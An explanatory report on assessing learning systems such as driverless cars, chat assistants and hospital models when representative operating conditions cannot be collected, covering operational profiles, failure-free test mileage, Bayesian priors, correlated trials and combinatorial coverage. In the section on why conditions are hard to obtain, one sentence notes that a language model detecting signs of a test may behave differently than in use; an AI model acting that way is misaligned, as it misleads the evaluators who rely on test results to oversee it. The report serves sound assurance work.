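# Testing learning systems when representative operating conditions cannot be collected

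## How testing normally works and what learning systems change

A learning system is a computer system whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples include driverless cars, chat assistants and models that predict which hospital patients will deteriorate. Developers test such a system before release by running it on a set of cases, comparing what it did with what it should have done, and counting the failures. The count is informative only if the cases resemble those the system will meet after release. For many learning systems, nobody can collect such cases in advance, so whoever approves or refuses a release needs other evidence, or at least a clear idea of what is missing.

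A system's operating conditions are the inputs, surroundings, users and other agents it meets in use that can affect whether it fails. For a driverless car, one such condition is a low sun shining into the camera. Makers usually take responsibility for only some of these conditions. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the maker says the system may operate, such as city streets without snow and with a speed limit under 50 kilometres an hour. Handling snow badly would not by itself contradict this maker's claim, but continuing to drive once snow starts would be a different kind of failure, because the car would have left its domain.

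### What a passed test supports

A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying a billion of them every second would take some 580 years. Testers therefore try a few inputs and infer how the program will handle the rest. This inference needs justification because, as Musa and Ackerman (1989) pointed out in *Quantifying Software Validation*, an input that runs successfully may differ from one that fails by a single bit among thousands. Software engineers have justified the inference by grouping inputs that the program treats alike and by randomly sampling actual use.

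ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the course text of an international board that certifies software testers, teaches a method called equivalence partitioning. The tester divides the inputs into classes, or partitions, whose members the program should process in the same way. In theory, if one member exposes a defect, any other member would too, so "one test for each partition is sufficient". For example, a ticket machine might let children under 6 travel free, charge half fare from 6 to 15 and charge full fare from 16. Tests at ages 3, 10 and 40 cover the valid classes, and a negative age covers the invalid one. Since programmers often misplace the limits between classes, testers add values on either side of each limit. These values can still miss an error, as in ISTQB's example of a programmer who writes "x = 10" instead of "x ≤ 10". Tests at 10 and 11 both pass, but a test at 9 finds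 the error.

All of this depends on the classes being uniform. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a class homogeneous if the program succeeds on every member or fails on every member, and they show why a tester cannot simply arrange for this. Suppose the tester groups inputs that have the same required output and the same actual output. One successful test from each group would prove the program correct. But to form the groups, the tester must already know what the program does with every input, which would make the tests unnecessary. Their example is a program that classifies triangles by shape. It may pass a test by printing "equilateral" for an equilateral triangle, yet print the same for some isosceles triangle. This gap is often tolerable in ordinary software, because the programmer has usually written branches that follow the specification,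 and a tester can read the code to see where they lie.

Random sampling requires no such view of the program's insides. It requires the operational profile, which is the operating conditions together with how often each occurs. For a cash machine the profile might be 70% withdrawals, 25% balance enquiries and 5% deposits. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for suppliers of the European Space Agency, define statistical testing as testing in which a random process produces the cases with the same probabilities that they would have in actual use. Write p(x) for the probability of input x in use, and let f(x) be 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it does not. The probability of failure on the next input is then

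θ = Σ p(x) f(x)

and the share of failures in a sample that follows p(x) estimates θ, even though nobody knows where the failures lie. Musa and Ackerman made a routine of it: choose cases in proportion to the profile, record the running time between failures, and continue until the failure rate (the expected number of failures per unit of use) has fallen to the target at the desired level of confidence. If the target is very low, the running time becomes enormous.

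An invented example shows how strongly an estimated failure rate can depend on p(x). A camera system that reads road signs misreads 1 sign in 10 in rain and 1 in 10,000 in dry weather, and 2% of the signs it meets in use are wet. Its true failure rate is 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.0001, or about 2.1 misreadings per thousand signs. A tester who collected pictures only on dry days would report 0.1 per thousand, about a twentieth of the true rate. One who collected equal numbers of wet and dry pictures would count about 50 per thousand, but could recover the right figure by weighting the two groups at 2% and 98%. This second collection still counts as a representative sample, meaning a set of test cases in which each condition appears as often as in use, or with known weights that correct for the difference. Weighting can't correct the dry-day collection, because it contains no wet pictures. Strigini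 and Littlewood warn that, in theory, errors in the profile can push the estimate to any value between 0 and 1.

Testers looking for faults have good reason to pick unusual inputs, and Hamlet and Taylor do not discourage it. But they argue that only tests that mimic the operational profile can give confidence in everyday performance. Such tests are often practical for conventional software. Strigini and Littlewood cite John Musa's experience at AT&T, where a fifth of one telephone system's operations made up 90% of its use. Musa estimated that a project with ten developers and 100,000 lines of code spent about two person-months on its profile.

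### What changes when the behaviour is learned

In traditional software, a person turns requirements into decision logic. In a learning system, an algorithm derives that logic from a dataset, and people find the result hard to interpret (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023, *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*). A neural network's program code is generic and fairly simple, and is seldom the source of a failure. Grossmann, Wiesbrock and Motta (2021), in *Testing ML-based Systems*, identify the parameter settings produced by training as a major source of failures and consider those settings nearly impossible to test systematically.

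This undermines the method of classes. A tester can still write down the class "pictures that contain a pedestrian", but no line of code corresponds to it. The model may treat pedestrians in dark coats at dusk differently from all the others, and testers cannot look up where that boundary runs because nobody wrote it. Measuring how much of the code the tests have exercised doesn't help, since a single picture passes through nearly all of it. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, argues that learned systems still have no meaningful coverage criterion, and that exercising a network's neurons is not the same as covering the situations that matter for safety. Testers of conventional systems also like to try the hardest cases and infer success on the easier ones. According to Sifakis, simulation experiments show that this inference is not reliable for driving systems, since one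 that gets through a complex intersection may fail in a simpler scenario.

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) explores whether a tester can make the classes small enough to assume uniformity safely for classifiers, systems that assign each input to a category. The method divides the input space into small cells, estimates how reliably the classifier labels the inputs in each one, and weights the cells by the operational profile. However, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the data. Even a 28-by-28-pixel image with only black and white pixels has 2^784 possible values, roughly a 1 followed by 236 zeros. The paper therefore proposes ranking the cells by how often inputs fall into them in use and checking only the top ones, until together they account for a chosen share of use. This is sensible,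 but it depends entirely on the profile, and the paper leaves open how to build an accurate one for such inputs. Dong, Huang and colleagues also combine cells with a profile in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021). They knew of only two other recent works on testing machine-learning components that explicitly took the operational profile into account.

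Random sampling, by contrast, treats the program as a black box, so in principle it works as well for a learned model as for a written one. But developers lack a representative sample of operating conditions. They usually take one collection of data, train the model on most of it and hold back the rest as a test set. Grossmann and colleagues give the standard rule that developers should select the test data independently of the training data but with the same probability distribution. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its examples, but it does not make the collection resemble use, so a good score supports a claim only about further cases from the same collection. Developers cannot easily correct the collection either because, as Grossmann and colleagues observe, nobody knows the original distribution, and the choice of examples rests on a best guess.

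A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in the training or test data and those in use. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues give the example of software that finds polyps, small growths, in medical images. Its detection rate fell significantly when the images came from a different medical centre or the lighting changed, even though the developers had used training methods meant to help it generalise. Testing on held-out images from the original centres would not have revealed the drop. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues doubt that testers can generate the missing cases artificially, because that would require an accurate model of where real inputs lie among all possible ones, which they consider as hard to build as a network that generalises perfectly. Their doubt seems fair for estimating failure rates, which requires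 the right distribution of inputs, p(x), but too pessimistic for finding failures, where an imperfect generator may be enough.

Older testing techniques are still useful for learning systems. ISO (2025) has issued a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, on how to apply its established software-testing standards to AI systems. A tester of a sign reader should try one wet sign, but should not assume that the result holds for all wet signs.

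### Knowing the right answer

Even a perfect sample of inputs is useless if the tester cannot tell whether the outputs are correct. Strigini and Littlewood call any entity that decides whether a test run succeeded or failed an oracle. A program that computes square roots has an easy oracle, since the tester can square the answer and compare it with the input. For an arbitrary input to a learned model, there may be no oracle, which is known as the test oracle problem. It especially affects data from real use, such as images recorded on the road, because the data comes without labels.

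The problem is worse for some tasks than others. Sifakis contrasts a controller that turns a measured distance into a speed command, which a tester can check against a formula, with a language model that answers questions in words. A tester can look up whether Paris is the capital of France, but two judges may disagree about whether the same answer is fair or appropriate.

Metamorphic and differential testing can partly substitute for knowing the correct output. In metamorphic testing, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe, the tester checks a relation between outputs instead of checking each output separately. For example, if a model labels a picture and a slightly brighter copy differently, it has made an error, whatever the true label is. In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to several models built for the same task, such as steering a car, and investigates any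 disagreement. Neither method catches an error that a model makes on every copy or that every model makes.

### Why representative conditions are hard to obtain

Some operating conditions are rare. Strigini and Littlewood cite an analysis of field data by E. N. Adams, who found that about 30% of the faults in the systems studied would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation. If all failures were equally serious, such faults would hardly matter, and random sampling would be appropriate because it finds the frequent ones first. On the road, failures differ in severity, and a hazard that hardly ever appears in ordinary traffic can still kill someone.

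Other conditions are missing from the list because nobody foresaw them. Strigini and Littlewood note that predictions of how people will use management information systems are often inaccurate, because users use new functions in ways the designers had not imagined. The same guidelines describe how adding a feature can change how often people use the old ones, so a profile that was accurate last year may now be wrong. For example, a chat assistant that gains the ability to read documents will probably receive more contracts and fewer trivia questions.

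Other operating conditions cannot be collected because creating them would be dangerous or illegal. No operator will bring a working reactor close to an accident to test whether the software shuts it down, and the engineers who tested the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England had to develop a test harness with a reactor simulator. Testers of a driverless car are not allowed to send a real child running out between parked cars.

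Testing can also change the conditions being tested. When a safety driver grabs the wheel, nobody learns whether the car would have crashed. If a hospital model predicts that a patient is about to deteriorate and doctors act on the prediction, the patient may stay well, and the records will show what looks like a false alarm. A language model that detects signs of a test may respond differently than it would in use.

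Some operating conditions are expensive to collect but still obtainable. A company can send its cars north for a winter to collect night driving in snow, so its test plan should include that condition and budget for it. Other conditions cannot be collected at any price. The ways in which ten million people will use a new assistant, for example, do not exist until it is released. Demonstrating a very low failure rate falls between these cases, because any single hour of testing is obtainable but the total may exceed the time the maker has. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back after twenty years on their work about the most critical software, Littlewood and Strigini recall that developers often could not demonstrate the required dependability before operation with the means available, whether by testing or by appeal to good engineering practice. For critical systems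 the problem is also circular, because the best evidence comes from real operation, which nobody should permit without evidence.

An assessor who cannot collect representative operating conditions starts by stating the claim about the system and calculating how much testing would support it. The assessor then lists the operating conditions and samples those within reach. Simulation can supply some of the rest, if the assessor also checks whether the simulator is believable. For a language model, the developer can also replay recorded conversations to forecast its behaviour. The system is then monitored while it runs and released in stages, with each stage depending on the results of the last. Finally, the assessor has to judge what all the evidence together can establish.

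## Stating the claim and calculating how much testing it needs

Nobody can test the claim that a car is safe, because no result would contradict it. An assessor needs a claim that names a type of failure, a unit of use, a maximum rate, the conditions in which that rate holds, and the confidence required. For a driverless car, the claim might be that the current software causes fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on city streets without snow, with 95% confidence. Before anyone pays for a test, the assessor can use such a claim to calculate how much testing it needs.

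### Choosing what to count

The unit of use depends on how the system can do harm. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) suggests a rate per hour for software that controls a dangerous process continuously. For a reactor's emergency shutdown system, which acts only when something else has gone wrong, it suggests the probability of failure on each demand. For flight controls, a rate per flight may be better than a rate per hour, because dangerous failures are most likely at take-off and landing. The unit also affects how rare a failure seems. A chat assistant that gives one dangerous answer per 10,000 conversations would give a thousand a day if it held ten million conversations daily.

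Statistics cannot determine what the maximum rate should be. Nidhi Kalra of RAND, an American policy research organisation, told a congressional committee that people disagreed about how safe driverless cars should be (Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*). Some people would accept no risk, while some policymakers might allow cars that drive less safely than the average driver if early use improved them quickly. Most calculations use the human rate as the benchmark.

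The type of failure matters because some failures happen much more often than the harm they lead to. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through an example from ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on hazards that arise without a fault. An automatic emergency brake sometimes brakes needlessly, and a car behind may then run into it. In the example, needless braking must be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. This limit is strict because most needless braking hurts nobody. If one such event in ten led to a collision, the maker could allow ten times as many and would need a tenth of the test distance, but would have to justify the one-in-ten figure.

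### Testing without a failure

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial, where a trial might be a mile or a conversation, and that the trials are independent. It gets through n trials without failing with probability (1 − p)^n. The assessor wants this probability to be small for any system that is too dangerous to accept. The confidence C is one minus that probability:

C = 1 − (1 − p)^n

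Solving for n gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

n ≈ −ln(1 − C) / p

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is nearly 3, so showing that the failure rate is below p takes 3/p trials without a failure. This is called the rule of three. Conversely, after n trials without a failure, 3/n is an upper confidence bound, which is a ceiling on the failure rate calculated by a method that is right in at least 95% of cases. For example, 3,000 conversations without a dangerous answer support a ceiling of one in 1,000.

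Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% changes the 3 to 4.6, which requires about 50% more trials. Showing that the failure rate is ten times lower requires ten times as many trials.

The stopping distance in ISO 21448 has the same form. Betschinske and colleagues give it as

τ = −ln(α) / A

where τ is the distance to drive without the hazardous event, A is the highest acceptable rate per unit of distance, and α is the chance of passing a system that only just misses the standard, so α = 1 − C. The formula assumes that events occur independently and at a constant average rate, and that the route covers the situations that matter. ISO 21448 does not prescribe a confidence level, and its example uses 67%. By the formula, 99% would take slightly more than four times the distance. (Betschinske and colleagues put the factor at 4.6, which would fit a starting point of 63%.)

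Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% describes the test: if the true rate were above the ceiling, a clean run of this length would happen at most 5% of the time. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the system is good enough. To calculate that kind of probability, an assessor must also use some belief held before the test.

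### How many miles for a driverless car

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this calculation to driverless cars. American roads saw 32,719 deaths in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to travel without a death to support the claim that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 test cars, larger than any then known, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, driving 24 hours a day at an average of 25 miles an hour, or about 22 million miles a year. Google's 55 cars had driven some 1.3 million miles without a death, which by the rule of three supports an upper limit of about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly 200 times the human rate.

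A test with no deaths gives only an upper limit on the death rate. Estimating the rate takes far longer, because the precision depends on how many deaths occur. With x deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate. For a margin of 20%, x must be (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes even more miles. A test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need 11 billion miles if the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than the human rate, and 215 billion if it were 5% lower.

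Kalra and Paddock made the same calculations for reported injuries and crashes, which are far more common. The times in brackets are for the imagined fleet of 100 cars.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
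| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

So a well-funded company could test a claim about injuries or crashes before release. The top row is a minimum, though, since it assumes no injuries or crashes, and driverless cars had already had both. The human benchmark is also uncertain because drivers do not report every crash. Kalra and Paddock cite estimates that would raise the human crash rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles. If a company logs every minor collision and compares its total with police reports, its cars will look less safe than they are. A low crash rate also does not establish a low death rate, because a car that rarely has minor collisions could still have a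 rare failure at high speed.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety before release by test driving alone. Robotaxi fleets have since driven far more miles than the test fleets of 2016, but they drove them in public service, so the public shared the risk while the evidence was being collected.

### One failure in a billion

Some software would need even more testing than the mileage calculated for deaths. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that a critical system on a civil airliner have fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour. The figure is reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure from that system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

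In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing a similar requirement would take. If a system has a 10^-9 probability of failing during a 10-hour mission, its mean time to failure is about 10^10 hours. A single copy under test would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. Testing ten thousand copies at once would reduce this to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought that budgets rarely allowed more than ten. By the rule of three, a failure-free demonstration at 95% confidence would take three times as long.

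During testing, however, developers fix the faults they find, and the time between failures grows. A reliability growth model fits a curve to these times and extrapolates it, in the hope of predicting a low failure rate without observing one. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. For a system that handles ten inputs a second, the required probability is 2.8 × 10^-15 per input, which the fitted curve reaches after 23 fixes. But the 23rd fault causes failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the curve stays accurate that far out.

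According to Littlewood and Strigini, this happens because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In their data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Most growth models also assume that repairs work, but a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount. The assumption seems especially weak for a learned model, because retraining it on one failure can change its behaviour elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues likewise accept growth models for planning road tests, but reject safety claims that extrapolate the trend in how often human drivers take over.

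Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive few inputs. Such a system has few opportunities to fail, and if testers can run each input quickly, they can compress years of use into a short test. At a tenth of a second per input, testing to the same 10^-9 requirement takes over a million years for a system that gets ten inputs a second, 32 years for one input an hour, 1.3 years for one a day and 16 days for one a month. Butler and Finelli warn that systems with less frequent inputs usually need longer to run each one, and that someone must also decide whether each answer is correct. Many learning systems seem suited to this kind of testing. A hospital model that assesses each patient once a day, for example, can process a year of records in minutes, but the test is still limited by the number of independent patients whose outcomes are known.

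### What a belief held before the test can save

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics lets them use that knowledge. The assessor expresses belief about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with the test results to obtain the posterior. Littlewood and Strigini asked how much this method could reduce the testing needed.

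They began with an assessor who has almost no prior opinion and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After a time t₀ without failure, this assessor's probability that the system will survive a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability of surviving is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To expect an even chance of surviving 10^9 hours, the assessor would have to watch 10^9 hours of failure-free running. Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, so they also tried more informed ones. In one of their examples, the requirement is an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the test lasts a thousand. To meet that requirement, the assessor must already believe before the test that the system has a 46% chance of surviving the million hours, because a thousand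 failure-free hours raise that chance by only about four percentage points.

A strong prior would have to come from another source, such as the developer's record. But if an assessor starts without an opinion of a development method and sees it succeed on all n products, the probability that it succeeds on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in a row, the next product still has a 1-in-12 chance of missing its target.

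A full prior is also hard to specify, because it assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates and nobody has evidence for all of that. Analysts often choose a convenient curve, and when a test produces no failures, the shape of that curve can determine the result. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, for instance 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some engineering goal. Many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

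For a failure-free test, Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior puts all its weight on two points. Write ε for the engineering goal, θ for the assessor's prior confidence that the system meets it, and p for the rate in the claim. The worst prior places θ exactly at ε, so that the good system is no better than it has to be, and places the rest just above p, where a bad system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. To reach confidence c, the assessor then needs approximately

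n ≈ ln[ (1 − θ)/θ × c/(1 − c) ] / (p − ε)

failure-free miles. Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the human death rate, with a goal a hundred times lower. An assessor who is 90% confident in the goal needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million. One who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. By the same formula, even odds give about 273 million, so prior belief saves testing only if the assessor already thinks that the car probably meets the goal. At 95% prior confidence the formula gives zero miles, because the assessor has reached the required confidence before the car leaves the garage.

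The saving therefore depends on justifying the 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods because it need not use machine learning. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise presents fairly high prior confidence as a way to reduce testing to a feasible amount. Betschinske and colleagues are more sceptical. They know of no standard method for turning experience with earlier vehicles into a prior, and they point out that small software changes can cause large shifts in behaviour. Until such a method exists, they recommend a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible, which returns the requirement to 275 million miles. Both sides accept the formula but disagree over whether an assessor can honestly claim 90% confidence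 that an untested car is a hundred times safer than a person. For a system whose safety depends mostly on a learned model, that claim looks very hard to defend.

### What one failure does to the total

A tester can allow for up to k failures by adding the probabilities of 0 through k failures. For 95% confidence, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.7 if the plan allows one failure, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. Allowing one death would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

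The tester has to choose this number in advance. Suppose a company plans for no deaths, has one, and then extends the test to 435 million miles. The extension gives a car exactly at the limit a second way to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. For this reason, Betschinske and colleagues say that a failed test of this type requires a new test, after a modification if the failure was serious enough. They also describe sequential tests, whose rules let the tester check the results continuously. These help when failures occur, but they seldom shorten the minimum distance.

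After a fault is repaired, it is more cautious to keep both the failure and the earlier successes in the count, and to assume that the repair changed nothing, than to discard the failure. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) reports that Littlewood and Wright showed this in 1997.

Under conservative Bayesian inference, a failure raises the required mileage much more. By the formula of Zhao and colleagues, the assessor who needed 69 million failure-free miles would need about 1.56 billion in total after a single death. The assessor has said only that a good car's death rate is below the goal, so the worst prior can put that rate as low as the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10^-15 per mile. If good cars' death rates are that low, a death is very strong evidence that this car is not one of them.

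Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that what is recorded about a failure also matters. They considered a driverless car's safety monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Many logs record only that a failure occurred. An assessor using such a log might lump the two types together, apply conservative Bayesian inference and believe the result is cautious.

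Counting the two types of failure together makes no difference until a failure occurs, but it can then make a large one. In an example with 9 × 10^11 correct decisions before the failure, assessors who did not know its type needed about 10^10 further correct decisions to regain their confidence, while an assessor who did know needed about 10^13. That assessor had grounds to believe that neither type of failure could be rarer than a stated minimum rate. Without those grounds, no finite number of correct decisions was enough. The worst prior could then rule out an acceptable monitor ever making the type of error that had just occurred, so one such error would prove the monitor unacceptable. An assessor whose log does not record the type of failure cannot apply this reasoning, and so reaches a more favourable conclusion.

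The infinite figure depends on an extreme prior that few people would hold, and Salako and Muhammad present their numbers as illustrations. The practical point still holds, because the method is conservative only with respect to the evidence it is given. If the types are missing, they recommend calculating the confidence for every possible split between the two types and reporting the lowest. Logging the type from the start is better, although after an intervention an analyst must reconstruct what would have happened if no one had intervened.

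### Trials that are not independent

All these formulas assume that trials are independent, but real trials often succeed or fail together. A car that enters a patch of fog may make several mistakes in a row, and an error can corrupt a program's memory and cause more errors. Suppose a tester collects 100 conversations from each of 300 users, and each user's conversations either all go well or all go badly. The test then has only 300 independent trials, not 30,000, so the ceiling on the failure rate is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

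Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended conservative Bayesian inference to cases where the assessor does not know whether trial outcomes are correlated. Their model has one probability that a trial fails and another that a trial fails when the previous one failed. Failures cluster if the second is higher. In their example, the assessor is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. As failure-free tests accumulate, confidence in the 1-in-10,000 claim rises at first and then falls.

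Confidence can fall as a failure-free run gets longer because a system that is very good but imperfect should eventually fail. A flaw in the test, such as cases that are all easy or a checking procedure that overlooks failures, better explains an endless clean record, so any initial suspicion of such a flaw grows with the run. A few isolated failures can then leave the assessor more confident than none would, because they show that the test can produce failures and detect them. Confidence does not fall in this way if the assessor has grounds to think that the software may contain no faults at all. Salako and Zhao consider this possible for a simple reactor protection system but not for driving software that relies on machine learning. The result describes a worst case, so it is a poor guide to how many miles to plan, but it is a good reason to check the test itself when no failures appear.

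### What an update does to the evidence

Test mileage counts only for the software version that drove it. If a company updates its software every month, Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars covers about 1.8 million miles per version. That is just enough for the failure-free claim about reported crashes, but too little for the one about injuries.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old evidence an assessor can keep. Version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the assessor with 90% prior confidence in the goal. The company then releases version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further miles. At 99% confidence that it is no worse, B needs 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% it needs 170 million. The last figure is more than A needed from scratch, because the assessor had strong direct evidence about A's design and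 has only a comparison for B. An assessor with equally good evidence about B's design could require fewer miles by using it. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city. For such moves, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds that old mileage helps, but that the benefit levels off as the mileage grows.

Being 99% sure that retraining a model made nothing worse is a strong claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* says that every software version needs some road testing of its own, and Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the periods between significant updates.

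A chat assistant's version can be hard to define. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), the assessed configuration includes the model's parameters, the operator's standing instructions, the documents the model can retrieve, the filters around it and the rules that route questions to different models. A change to any of these can invalidate part of the assessment. The paper therefore recommends that a claim state which versions it covers and which changes require a new assessment.

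### Which claims direct testing can support

Direct testing is feasible if the maker can obtain about 3/p independent trials that follow the operational profile, judge each one correctly, and finish before the system changes. Many useful claims meet these conditions. To show that a chat assistant gives a dangerous answer in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, a tester needs 30,000 conversations without one, which people could read in 1,000 hours at two minutes each. For 1 in 10 million, the reading would take a million hours. To show that a hospital model misses fewer than 1 in 100 deteriorating patients, the hospital needs 300 such patients with no misses, or about 775 if the plan allows three misses. If 2% of patients deteriorate, the hospital needs records from 15,000 patients for the first plan and about 39,000 for the second, which a large hospital can supply. British guidelines that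 Littlewood and Strigini cite forbid anyone to assume a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software in a nuclear plant. Testers can demonstrate that rate with 30,000 simulated demands and no failures.

Testing a fleet of driverless cars before release can establish its injury rate but not its death rate. Testing the injury rate takes months if the fleet performs almost perfectly, and years if it is only somewhat better than human drivers. Testing also cannot show that a system meets a 10^-9 requirement if the system takes inputs continuously.

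Dividing a claim into parts can sometimes make it practical to test. Betschinske and colleagues describe an emergency brake that intervenes needlessly only after it has wrongly predicted a collision. Wrong predictions are much more common than needless braking, so a tester can estimate their rate sooner and multiply it by the share that leads to braking. That share needs its own evidence, and a figure from an older model of the brake may not hold for the new one. Importance sampling, which tests rare conditions more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards, can also reduce the number of trials. Littlewood and Strigini favour designs that demand less of the software, for example by adding a separate safety mechanism, so that no single program has to meet a requirement that nobody can verify.

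## Listing the conditions and sampling those that can be reached

A claim about how a self-driving car performs on city streets without snow covers rain at dusk, roadworks, glare and cyclists on the wrong side of the road. If the tests miss one of these conditions, the assessor has no evidence about it, however many miles the car has driven. The assessor therefore lists the conditions, collects test cases for those that can be reached, and corrects the results for the difference between the test cases and real use.

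### Factors, levels and combinations

Engineers usually describe an operational design domain as a set of factors, each with a few levels. For a driverless car, light might be a factor with five levels: full daylight, low sun, dusk, lit streets at night and unlit streets at night. Weather, road layout and traffic density would be other factors. For a chat assistant, the factors might include language, subject, conversation length and whether the user has attached a document. Carmakers can start from published standards such as ISO 34503 and the British Standards Institution's PAS 1883, both cited in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024).

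Some factors, such as speed or the intensity of rain, have no natural levels, so the tester must divide them into bands. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls for tests at both edges of each band where feasible, much as testers of ordinary software try values on either side of a limit. It also sets a minimum number of tests for each chosen combination of bands, then searches for the smallest set of tests that meets all the requirements.

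The list of combinations soon becomes too long to test in full. Ten factors with five levels each give 5^10, or 9,765,625, combinations. At one minute each, testing them all once would take over 18 years. The tester can delete impossible combinations, such as heavy snow at 30 °C, but adding an eleventh factor with five levels would multiply the total by five.

A common compromise is pairwise coverage, which requires every pair of levels from two different factors to appear together in at least one test. With three factors of two levels each, four tests are enough, instead of eight:

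| Test | Light | Weather | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | City |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Motorway |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Motorway |
| 4 | Night | Rain | City |

The tests cover night with rain, night on a motorway, and rain on a motorway. None combines all three, so a car that fails only on a motorway at night in the rain would pass.

The saving grows with the number of factors. Ten factors with five levels each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, so there are 1,125 pairs of levels to cover. One test covers 45 of them, so the tester needs at least 25 tests. The actual minimum is somewhat higher, because 25 tests are enough only for up to six factors with five levels. With ten, some pairs have to repeat. Covering every combination of three levels takes at least 5^3, or 125, tests, and covering every combination of six takes at least 15,625.

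### What covering every pair supports

A pairwise test set will expose any failure that always occurs when two particular levels are combined, whatever the other factors are. The case for testing only small combinations is empirical. According to NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, a web page from the American standards institute that develops these methods, all or nearly all failures in the software studied involved no more than six factors. NIST therefore recommends covering combinations of five to seven factors for high assurance. With ten factors at five levels each, that takes at least 3,125 tests for combinations of five and 78,125 for combinations of seven. Running that many tests is possible in simulation but would be very hard with a fleet on the road.

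Testing only pairs of conditions would miss many combinations of three or more. NIST describes a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that involved four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. With five levels per factor, 25 tests cover at most 4% of all four-way combinations.

For a learned model, even the guarantee about pairs is weak, because a pair of levels rarely makes the model fail every time. Suppose a car misses one pedestrian in ten at night in the rain. A single test in those conditions will pass nine times out of ten. The tester needs 29 tests of that pair to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

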